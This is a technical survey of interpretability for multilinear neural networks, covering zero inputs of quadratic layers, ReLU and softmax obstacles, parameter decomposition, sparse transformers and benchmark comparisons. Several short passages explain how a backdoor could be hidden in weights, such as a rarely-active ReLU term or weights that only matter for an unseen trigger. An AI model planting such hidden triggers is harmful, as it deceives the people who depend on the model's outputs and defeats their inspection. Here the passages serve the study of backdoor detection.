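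The problem over the real numbers is also NP-hard when there are as many equations as unknowns. In this case, we can define an eigenvector of the tensor as a nonzero x with B(x, x) = λx, so a zero input is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Hillar and Lim proved that even approximating a real eigenvector is NP-hard if the ratios between its entries must be correct to within ¾.

It may be impossible to write a solution down efficiently. Barvinok and Rudelson (2021) point out in *When a system of real quadratic equations has a solution* that equations can force repeated squaring. If x₁ = 2 and each later unknown is the square of the one before, thirty squarings give a number with over 300 million digits.

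NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm works for every set of weights, unless colouring puzzles have fast algorithms too. The zero inputs of a trained model may still be easy to find, because training isn't designed to encode colouring puzzles, and typical cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy. But someone who wanted to hide a zero input could choose the weights deliberately.

The problem can still be hard in the worst case when there are many more input variables than outputs. If we add any number of unused variables to a hard system, plus one equation that sets the sum of their squares to zero, which forces them all to be zero over the real numbers, the real-number problem is as hard as before.

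Fixing the number of outputs helps in theory. Barvinok (2020), in *Testing systems of real quadratic equations for approximate solutions*, notes that polynomial-time algorithms exist if either the number of equations or the number of unknowns is fixed, though their running time is exponential in that number. The method in *Polynomial-time computing over quadratic maps I* finds a point in every connected piece of the solution set. For n inputs, it takes about n^k steps, where k is proportional to the number of equations. Even if k were only 10 for ten equations, 512 inputs would require about 10²⁷ steps.

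### Searching by descent

The obvious practical method is to minimise ½|B(v, v)|² over vectors of length 1. Without the length restriction, the search would shrink v to zero. The search starts from a random v, then repeatedly moves v a small step against the gradient 2Σᵢ yᵢQᵢv, where yᵢ = vᵀQᵢv, and rescales it to length 1. When the value stops falling, the search records v and restarts from another random point.

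For the layer with outputs x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, the search minimises ½x₁²(1 − x₁²). It ends on the plane x₁ = 0 if x₁² starts below ½, and on the line x₂ = x₃ = 0 if x₁² starts above ½. About 71% of random starts lead to the plane and 29% to the line, so a single run would miss one of the two.

The search can also get stuck. Suppose y₁ = x₁² − x₂² + 2x₃² and y₂ = 4x₁x₂. The input (1, 0, 0) gives the outputs 1 and 0, and any small move along the unit sphere makes the output vector longer, so a search that starts nearby stops there, even though (0, √2, 1) is a zero input. If a run ends at zero, we can confirm the result by putting the input it found, v, into the layer, but if every run ends above zero, a zero input may still exist.

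With only one output, no such trap exists as long as Q has eigenvalues of both signs. At every point where the output isn't zero, the value slopes or curves downwards in some direction.

Montanari and Subag (2024), in *On Smale's 17th problem over the reals*, studied a search for solutions to random systems that uses curvature instead of the gradient. Each step finds a direction at right angles to v along which the quantity being minimized curves sharply downwards, moves whichever way along it lowers the value, and rescales v. They proved that if there are at most about n − A√(n log n) equations, for some constant A, the search finds a solution in polynomial time with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The point it returns is close enough to an exact solution that Newton's method then roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step.

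The mathematician Steve Smale asked in 1998 for a fast way to solve random systems with n − 1 equations. Others have since solved the version over the complex numbers, but *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) describes the result over the real numbers as a solution to a simplified version with fewer equations. A ten-output classifier would have few enough equations for this result if n is large, but the theorem assumes random coefficients, and a trained classifier's coefficients are not random.

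Constant terms and high degrees make the search harder. Montanari and Subag (2023) studied random equations with constant terms, which may have no real solution even when there are fewer equations than unknowns. For one family of tenth-degree equations, a physics calculation that isn't fully rigorous predicts that solutions exist up to about 0.41 equations per unknown, but their search algorithm succeeds only up to about 0.35. They outlined a proof that no algorithm succeeds beyond this point if small changes in the coefficients can cause only small changes in its answer. Deep multilinear models with biases have both constant terms and high degrees, so a failed search on such a model may be only weak evidence that no zero input exists.

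Mathematicians often turn a high-degree system into a quadratic one by giving each intermediate product its own unknown. A stack of bilinear layers already has this form if we treat the hidden activations as unknowns. However, the quadratic system is much larger and just as hard to solve in the worst case.

### Pairs of inputs

A related problem is to find two different vectors u and v with B(u, v) = 0. Two such inputs don't interact, so the output for u + v is the sum of the outputs for u and v.

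If we fix u, B(u, v) is the matrix B(u, ·) times v. The unit vector v that makes B(u, v) shortest is the matrix's right singular vector with the smallest singular value. We can then fix this v, find the best u in the same way, and keep alternating. The length of B(u, v) never increases, but it can settle above zero.

If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the matrix B(u, ·) has more columns than rows, so every u has an exact nonzero solution v and alternating is unnecessary. With ten outputs and 512 inputs, each u has at least 502 linearly independent solutions.

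However, a pair doesn't usually give a zero input. In the layer with outputs x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) don't interact, but their outputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only a pair with u = v would give a zero input, and the alternating method doesn't force the two vectors to be equal.

A pair (u, v) satisfies B(u, v) = 0 exactly when the rank-1 matrix uvᵀ lies in the null space of the tensor flattened to one row per output. In *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025) analysed an algorithm for finding such matrices from *Computing linear sections of varieties* (2022). For a subspace of n × n matrices in general position, they proved that the algorithm finds all the rank-1 matrices used to build the subspace if its dimension is at most ½(n − 1)(n − 2). The algorithm can also certify that there are no others.

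For a layer with m outputs, the null space has dimension at least n² − m, so this guarantee requires m to be at least about half of n². A layer with ten inputs would need 64 outputs. Neither classifiers nor transformer layers have nearly that many. (The null space of a symmetrised tensor isn't in general position either, since it contains every antisymmetric matrix.)

*Quantum entanglement, sum of squares, and the log rank conjecture* (2017) gives an algorithm that works for any subspace that contains a rank-1 matrix. It returns a rank-1 matrix within a chosen relative distance of the subspace. But its running time grows roughly exponentially with √n, so it too is impractical for a layer with hundreds of inputs.

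### Solving small systems exactly

Algebraic solvers eliminate unknowns one at a time, as one does by hand. Consider

x₁² + x₂² − 5x₃² = 0 and x₁x₂ − 2x₃² = 0.

If x₃ = 0, the other two must also be zero, so we can scale any nonzero solution to have x₃ = 1. The second equation then gives x₂ = 2/x₁, and substituting this into the first gives x₁⁴ − 5x₁² + 4 = 0. So x₁ is 1, −1, 2 or −2, and the inputs sent to zero are (1, 2, 1), (−1, −2, 1), (2, 1, 1), (−2, −1, 1) and their multiples.

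Unlike descent, elimination finds every solution or proves that there are none. But eliminating one unknown has already raised the degree from two to four, and ten equations can lead to degree 1,024. Hillar and Lim observe that all known methods of this kind quickly become impractical as tensors grow, partly because just listing the solutions takes too long.

Finding zero inputs can still be feasible for a classifier with ten outputs. We can choose eleven random directions in its input space and search only their linear combinations. This gives ten equations in eleven unknowns, which typically have 1,024 complex solutions. Any real solution is a zero input of the whole classifier. If none is real, zero inputs may still exist outside these combinations, so we can try other directions.

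### Proving that there are none

The interaction matrices can sometimes prove that a layer sends no nonzero input to zero, which a failed search can't do. If some weighted sum of them has only positive eigenvalues, the same weighted sum of the outputs is positive for every nonzero input, so the outputs can't all be zero. A computer can look for such a sum efficiently with semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method.

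When no such sum exists, there is a nonzero matrix X without negative eigenvalues for which trace(QᵢX) = 0 for every i. If X has rank 1, it equals vvᵀ for a zero input v. Otherwise, it only gives several inputs whose outputs average to zero. For example, the outputs x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂ are both zero only when x₁ = x₂ = 0, yet the identity matrix satisfies both trace conditions. The identity is the sum of vvᵀ over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel.

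Barvinok and Rudelson found a condition that guarantees a real zero input in this situation. Suppose a change of coordinates has made the trace of each Qᵢ zero, and let A₁, …, Aₘ be an orthonormal basis for the space of weighted sums of the Qᵢ. If the largest eigenvalue of A₁² + … + Aₘ² is at most η/m for a certain constant η, a zero input exists. The condition is easy to check, but checking it doesn't find the zero input.

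Their proof works for η = 10⁻⁶, a value they did not try to improve. Since the trace of A₁² + … + Aₘ² is m, its largest eigenvalue is at least m/n, so the condition can hold only if n is at least m²/η, which is 100 million inputs for a layer with ten outputs. The test could become useful if the proof worked for a much larger η, but at present it can't confirm a zero input in any realistic classifier.

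### What this could offer for trained models

It is unclear whether anyone has used these methods to look for zero inputs in a trained multilinear model. The single-output case needs only the eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues already compute, so ties between two classes are the natural place to start.

A zero input for all ten outputs of a classifier would probably be less informative. Every class would tie on it, but such inputs are likely to be plentiful, and most would look nothing like a photograph. A zero input is more interesting for a layer with a skip connection, because it passes through unchanged. But such layers have as many outputs as inputs, and without biases they typically have no exact zero inputs. One would have to look instead for inputs to which the layer adds very little, and decide how little is enough.

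## What stops ordinary nonlinear models from being read in the same way?

The methods for multilinear models all start from one fixed tensor that gives the output for every input. An ordinary network has no such tensor, because its activation functions, softmax and normalisation aren't polynomials. Researchers have found partial workarounds, but each one is inexact, doesn't cover every input, or replaces the original model.

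### One ReLU unit

A unit that computes ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃) outputs 1 when all three inputs are 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the sum inside the ReLU to −2, so the unit outputs 0. Setting x₂ to zero instead lowers the sum to −1, and the output is again 0. Each of these two inputs seems responsible for the whole output, so the output can't be a sum of separate contributions.

A product such as x₁x₂ behaves the same way, since removing either factor makes it zero. But the output of a bilinear layer is a sum of terms with at most two inputs each, and removing an input deletes only the terms that contain it. If we know the output for every single input and every pair, we can work out the output for any larger set. This doesn't work for the ReLU unit:

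| Inputs present (each equal to 1) | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 |
| x₂ | 2 |
| x₃ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

Alone, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 2. Together they give 5, so they don't interact. Adding x₃ to x₁ cancels the 3, and adding x₃ to x₂ cancels the 2. Summing these individual and pairwise effects gives 3 + 2 − 3 − 2 = 0 for all three inputs, but the output is 1, so the three inputs also interact as a group. A quadratic function of 784 pixels has 307,720 terms, whereas a ReLU unit with 784 inputs can have a separate interaction for each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ − 1 groups of pixels.

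A single ReLU unit is easy to understand because it just computes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. A sum of hundreds of them is harder to understand because we can't merge their weights. We can combine two bilinear units by adding their interaction matrices, but ReLU(a·x) + ReLU(b·x) is generally not ReLU((a + b)·x), and no other single array can replace a and b.

### Zero on half of all inputs

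A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random input almost surely misses. This is because, along any line through a point where a polynomial of degree d isn't zero, it becomes a nonzero polynomial in one variable, which has at most d zeros. By contrast, ReLU(w·x + b) is zero on the whole half-space where w·x ≤ −b, which may contain nearly every input tested.

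This removes two guarantees that hold for multilinear models. The first is that a test using derivatives at random points can find the directions a model ignores. If x₁ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 6) is on for about one input in a billion, so the test will almost certainly give the wrong result that the unit ignores x₁. The second is that a backdoor must change the model's outputs, at least slightly, on almost every input. In a ReLU network, an attacker can add 100·ReLU(x₁ − 6) to one of the scores without changing any output for inputs with x₁ ≤ 6.

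Swish is closer to a polynomial in this respect, since it is zero only at zero. Two networks built from swish units that agree on a small ball of inputs also agree everywhere. This helps little in practice, because swish(−20) is about −0.00000004, and a difference that small disappears in rounding. Expanding swish into powers of z doesn't give a usable list of tensors either, because the series is infinite and converges only for z between −π and π.

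### One matrix for each pattern

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs zero. A network with one hidden layer and no biases therefore computes W₂D(x)W₁x, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. All inputs with the same on/off pattern share the matrix W₂DW₁ and form a linear region.

The network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has four regions:

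| Units on | Example input | Output in the region | Direction ignored in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (3, 1) | 2x₁ | (0, 1) |
| First only | (1, 3) | x₁ + x₂ | (1, −1) |
| Second only | (1, −3) | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) |
| Neither | (−3, 1) | 0 | Every direction |

Each region has its own null space, and no direction leaves the output unchanged in every region. Starting from (3, 1), we can raise x₂ to 3 without changing the output, but beyond that the second unit is off and the output rises with x₂.

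We would have to repeat the analysis for every region to read a ReLU network completely in this way. The small digit classifier that Li and Short fooled has 48 hidden units in two layers, which allows up to 2⁴⁸ patterns, or about 280 trillion. The 32 units in its first layer alone produce 4.3 billion patterns if their weight vectors are linearly independent. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 ReLU units, a normal size for a small language model, can have more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions. We could list only the patterns that occur in a dataset, but the description would then cover only those regions, a limitation it would share with recorded activations.

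### What every region ignores

The only directions that a ReLU network is certain to ignore everywhere are those in the null space of its first weight matrix, but it may ignore others too. Suppose it computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this equals (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, so the network's output doesn't depend on x₂, even though the null space of its first weight matrix contains only the zero vector. In a bilinear layer, such cancellations show up automatically when we add up the interaction matrices, but here we have to spot the identity or check every region.

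Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix. In the standard "base" model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, ViT-B/16, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 768, so it can preserve all the information in a patch. With 32 × 32 patches, the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so a patch can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the output of the matrix.

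Attention and nonlinear layers follow this first step, so researchers have to settle for approximate null spaces, such as the weak directions used in *SiNGER* or the directions that Garg and colleagues found real photographs hardly use. One could also search by gradient descent for a fixed pattern that barely changes the scores when added to any training image.

None of these approximate null spaces has the guarantees of an exact one. A model that ignores two directions exactly also ignores their sum and every multiple of either. But for the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (0, 0), adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) leaves the output at 0, while adding both, or adding (2, 0), raises it to 1. A pattern that proved harmless in a test may therefore matter when it is stronger or combined with another harmless pattern.

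### Softmax

In an attention head, softmax turns a list of scores s into shares e^(sⱼ)/Σₖ e^(sₖ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we delete the first token, the other two shares rise to 0.73 and 0.27, although their scores haven't changed. A token's contribution therefore depends on every other token in the text, through a denominator that no polynomial can reproduce. Freezing the attention pattern removes this problem only for the text that produced the pattern.

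Softmax does ignore one direction exactly. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the shares don't change. In a head without rotary position embedding, adding a fixed vector to every key shifts all of a position's scores equally, so we know without running the model that a bias on the keys has no effect.

### Does RMSNorm fit in a tensor network?

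Most current language models normalise the vector x before each attention and feed-forward layer. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides x by r, the square root of the average of the squared entries of x. Some supporters of tensor models say this step fits in a tensor network too.

Strictly speaking it doesn't. Doubling x leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, and the only polynomials with this property are constants. For bilinear layers, however, there is something to the claim. The layer uses the normalised vector twice, so

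D(L(x/r) ⊙ R(x/r)) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)/r².

The square root is gone, and r² is a quadratic function of x, so the output is a ratio of two quadratics, each with a fixed tensor.

This still works in a stack with skip connections. Write B(x, x) for D(Lx ⊙ Rx). After the first layer, the vector is x + B(x, x)/r², which equals (r²x + B(x, x))/r², a cubic divided by a quadratic. The next RMSNorm cancels the common denominator, and the same argument applies at each later layer. The final scores all share one positive denominator, so which one is highest depends only on their polynomial numerators. With normalisation, each layer triples the degree instead of doubling it, so twelve layers give degree 531,441 instead of 4,096.

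The argument fails for bilinear attention. Position j's contribution to position i contains xⱼ three times, so normalising divides it by rⱼ³. Because this power is odd, a square root remains, and the result is no longer a ratio of polynomials.

Even where the ratio exists, it doesn't preserve everything we might want to read. A normalised bilinear layer outputs zero for the same inputs as before, because dividing by a positive number can't turn a nonzero output into zero. But the directions it ignores usually change. For example, if a layer with two inputs computes x₁², its interaction matrix ignores x₂. With RMSNorm, the layer computes 2x₁²/(x₁² + x₂²), so changing x₂ from 0 to 1 when x₁ is 1 changes the output from 2 to 1. Dividing by an average length that stays fixed after training, as Dooms and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

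### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and passes the token only to those with the highest scores. Even if each expert is bilinear, the layer is not a polynomial, because a tiny change in the input can replace one expert with another and make the output jump.

Still, a router divides the inputs far more coarsely than ReLU units do. If it chooses two of eight experts, there are only 28 possible pairs, and each pair of bilinear experts has its own tensor. If the router's scores are linear, one can also read from its weights exactly when each pair applies, since expert a scores higher than expert b whenever (wₐ − w_b)·x is positive. One could therefore read a single layer by reading its eight experts and its router, but reading the whole model this way is impractical because a token that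 passes through 32 such layers has about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible routes.

### An exact matrix for one input

We can look for a matrix that is exact for a single text, instead of one array for all inputs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) does this for standard language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each nonlinear step in these models has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Swish, for example, multiplies z by the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

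Golden ran a model on a text, froze every A(x) at its value for that text, and differentiated the resulting function. This gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is little more than rounding error. For a text of eight tokens, the calculation took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds with Qwen 3 14B.

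The matrices had only a few large singular values. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions matched candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The input directions matched words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and other words with no clear connection to it.

The frozen matrices don't apply to other inputs. Swish multiplies z by a factor that equals 0.731 at z = 1. If we keep this factor at z = 2, we predict an output of 1.46, but the true output is 1.76. The factor also differs from the slope at z = 1, which is 0.93, so it mispredicts even small changes. Golden acknowledges that the matrices are very different a short distance from the original input and must be recomputed for every text. The null space of such a matrix therefore doesn't tell us what the model ignores.

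The tiny error is also weaker evidence than it looks. For any nonzero vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y, however y was produced. An exact match confirms that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the matrix describes how the model works.

A steering experiment offers more direct evidence. Golden computed the matrices at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to other texts and mixed the results into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrices contain information about the bridge. But the paper gives only three examples and calls them pilot results. A matrix with one dominant output direction also sends most inputs in roughly the same direction, so adding a fixed vector might have worked as well.

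### Fitting a quadratic to a trained layer

An approximation can cover many inputs at once. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that approximates a feed-forward layer with the smallest average squared error. They averaged over a Gaussian distribution of inputs, which assumes as little as possible beyond a mean and a covariance matrix.

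The Gaussian also makes the averages easy to compute. The best linear fit depends on the covariance between each input xⱼ and each hidden unit's output, ReLU(y). By Stein's lemma, this covariance equals the covariance between xⱼ and y multiplied by the probability that the unit is on. Both can be computed from the weights and the assumed distribution, without samples. Similar formulas cover quadratics and gated layers such as SwiGLU.

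A quadratic approximates a ReLU unit worst when the unit is rarely on. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, the best quadratic for ReLU(z) is about 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z², which explains 97% of the variance in the unit's output. For ReLU(z − 2), which is on for only 2.3% of inputs, the best quadratic explains 35%. A backdoor that depends on an unusual trigger is likely to use units that are rarely on.

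Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits. On artificial data with the same class means and covariances as the digits, quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Like a bilinear layer, these functions have interaction matrices with eigenvectors. During part of training, the top eigenvector for the digit 3 was recognisable as a 3.

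As the network trained, the linear fit began to get much worse between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was learning to use products of pixels during this period.

The best evidence that the fits describe the network came from changing the images. Belrose and Rigg removed the input directions that the linear fit relies on and gave the altered images to the original ReLU network. Its accuracy fell below 50% when they removed the four strongest directions, and to chance when they removed all ten (out of 784), although a person could still read the digits. The linear fit had correctly predicted a weakness of the network on images unlike its training data.

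The exact quadratic fit is hard to compute for large inputs. For 784 pixels, it requires a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the quadratics for independent standard Gaussian inputs and then fine-tuned them on samples, so their main quadratic results aren't purely closed-form. They consider degree two the highest feasible degree for large layers.

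A good average fit also doesn't limit the error on any one input. At z = 10, the quadratic for ReLU(z) gives about 25 instead of 10. (A researcher can also fine-tune a trained model until its layers really are bilinear, but this changes the model.)

### Quadratic functions of recorded activations

Bilinear autoencoders, which reconstruct the products of pairs of activations from dictionary entries of the form (l·x)(r·x), leave the original model unchanged.

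An activation vector of 1,000 numbers has a million such products, but training never has to list them. Let f contain the values of the dictionary entries, and let each row of B be the flattened matrix lrᵀ of one entry. The squared error is then

fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + |x|⁴,

and the entries of BBᵀ are just inner products between dictionary entries.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* applied this to the language model Qwen3-0.6B. It looked for groups of entries that act together, added the matrices in each group, and used the eigenvectors of the sum to choose three directions for plotting the activations. Roughly half of the 50 or so groups showed some curved structure. In one, the first digits of years lay on a circle, and in another, different uses of "new" formed a triangle. A sparse autoencoder would have to split such shapes into pieces because each of its entries is a single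 direction.

Because these autoencoders are multilinear, we can compare two of them exactly from their weights. Autoencoders trained from different random starts were over 99% similar, although the similarity dropped considerably between the sparsest and the densest versions. But we can read only the autoencoder's weights this way, not the language model's.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

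Other researchers keep the nonlinear functions and try to make the weights easier to read. *Parameter decomposition* splits a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) developed an early version and noted that bilinear layers are easier to decompose because of their simple form. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) found that this version needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, they replaced it with a method that needs less computation and tested it on small models.

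The latest version works on a complete but small language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and standard attention and normalisation. They split each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, which resemble the channels of a singular value decomposition, but there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix, and they don't have to be at right angles to each other.

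A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each position in a text. During training, the method weakens or removes the other pieces, both at random and in the combinations that do the most damage, and penalises any change in the output. It tests many combinations because two pieces can cancel each other out, in which case removing both might change nothing even though removing either one would.

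About 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one position. The loss, which is lower for better predictions, shows how much these pieces capture:

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Pieces that matter, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only the pieces that matter | 2.94 |

The difference of 0.23 matters because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails under a long enough search for the most damaging combination. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim that their method has reached the right level.

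The pieces helped the researchers follow computations spread over several attention heads, and the researchers edited some of them by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. However, both the decomposition and the predictions of what matters depend on text. If some weights matter only for a trigger that the text never contains, the method is unlikely to give them a piece of their own.

### Training with most weights at zero

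Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they replaced as many of the model's internal values as possible with their averages while keeping the error on that task low.

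Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the correct quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

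Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

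Fewer connections don't guarantee that each one has a simple explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual weights have one. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

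On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary version of the second model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a small standard language model. Sparsity helps, but even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no rule that passed. The rules also come from running the model on text, and they describe when a weight matters without explaining what it does.

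## Do multilinear models perform as well as standard ones?

Multilinear models take far less compute to train than weight-sparse transformers. In small language models, switching to bilinear feed-forward layers requires at most about 6% more training data. Switching attention as well brought the total increase to about 4% in the one direct comparison, which has several weaknesses. Nobody seems to have measured how these differences change as models grow.

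### Feed-forward layers

In 2020, Shazeer trained the same transformer with different feed-forward layers to fill in missing stretches of web text. A gated or bilinear layer has three weight matrices and a ReLU layer has two, so he gave the former a third fewer hidden units to keep parameters and computation equal. He then fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, ran a similar comparison with 223 million parameters and added translation from English to German. Lower losses and higher scores are better:

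| | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 2020 | 1.677 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Loss, 2021 | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 |
| SuperGLUE, 2020 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| SuperGLUE, 2021 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| Translation, 2021 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 27.0 |

The bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement in loss over ReLU in the first comparison and about 80% in the second. Most of SwiGLU's advantage therefore seems to come from multiplying two linear maps, and the swish adds a little more. In shorter runs that both papers repeated several times, the losses of these layers had standard deviations of at most 0.01, so SwiGLU's small lead is probably real. Scores on individual tasks are noisier. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the bilinear layer gave the most exactly correct answers of all the layers Shazeer tried. (The two comparisons aren't independent, since Shazeer took part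 in both and they share much of their code.)

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, however, the losses were almost identical, because the bilinear model completed more passes. Pearce and colleagues warn that more efficient code could change this result.

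The 6% figure may not hold for larger models. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in transformers of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size, reaching a 1% lower training loss, which the paper estimates could make pretraining 20–25% faster. The gap that Pearce and colleagues found was also about 1% of the loss, but 6% more data was enough to close it. Squared ReLU is a different layer, so these runs don't predict how well a large bilinear model would do.

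A theoretical argument also suggests that gated layers scale better than ordinary ones. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". Queiruga, in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, attributes it to the squared term that these layers contain. He argues that when networks learn to reproduce mathematical functions, doubling the number of parameters divides the loss by eight with gated layers and by four with ordinary ones. A bilinear layer has the squared term too, but the result doesn't apply to a single bilinear layer, because it computes only quadratics, however many hidden units it has. A bilinear network therefore needs more layers to fit anything more complicated.

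### Converting a trained model

Many open language models already use SwiGLU, so one can try to turn them into bilinear models by removing the swish. Pearce and colleagues did this with a version of swish that has an adjustable parameter β:

swish_β(z) = z/(1 + e^(−βz)).

At β = 1 this is the usual swish. At β = 0 it is z/2, and the factor of ½ can go into the weights, which leaves a bilinear layer.

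*Weight-based Decomposition* converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters originally trained on 3 trillion tokens, by setting β to 0 immediately in one version and lowering it gradually in another. Both versions reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens of further training on a single graphics card.

In the later paper, they lowered β over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. They also trained an unconverted copy on the same amount of text, because the new text differed from TinyLlama's original data and would itself have affected the loss. The bilinear model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than the copy's, and the gap was still shrinking. That gap is slightly larger than the one between ReLU and SwiGLU in Shazeer's comparison, although losses on different data aren't strictly comparable.

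The conversion took only 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of the original training. But this comparison measured only the loss, so we don't know whether the model kept all its abilities. The converted model also has softmax attention and normalisation, as before, so it doesn't equal one fixed tensor.

### Attention

Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He counted how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. The model with both replacements needed about 4% more batches than the standard one.

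Riggs's own estimate for bilinear attention is much wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax. This is partly because bilinear attention has two sets of query and key matrices, which gave these models about 10% more parameters. He tried to account for this by using differential attention, a published method he expected to be a fairer baseline. It did far worse than expected, possibly because of a bug or poor settings, so the comparison still has no good baseline with a similar number of parameters.

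Counting batches also ignores how long each one takes. Softmax attention ran much faster because Riggs had highly optimised code for it and none for bilinear attention. He also trained only one model for each combination, so some of the 4% could be due to chance.

Another problem is that other people had tuned the training code to train softmax models the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible. When Riggs trained models of that size, the tensor variants did much worse than the standard one. Riggs thinks this tuning is a more likely explanation for the better result at 500 million parameters than tensor models improving faster with size. Settling this would require training models of many sizes, with settings chosen separately for each architecture, and fitting a scaling law to their losses.

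Mongaras and Larson (2026) also tested polynomial attention in *2Mamba2Furious*. They trained language models of about 300 and 700 million parameters using the square of each attention score, which is bilinear attention with two identical sets of queries and keys. They describe the method as nearly as accurate as softmax attention.

However, their models also had two additions from the Mamba-2 architecture. One is a decay mask, which reduces the weight of older tokens by an amount that depends on the text. The other is a convolution, which mixes each token's queries, keys and values with those of the token before. Mongaras and Larson tested the additions separately in the smaller model with linear attention, which uses the scores without squaring them. The decay mask reduced the test loss from 3.13 to 2.88, and the convolution to 2.93.

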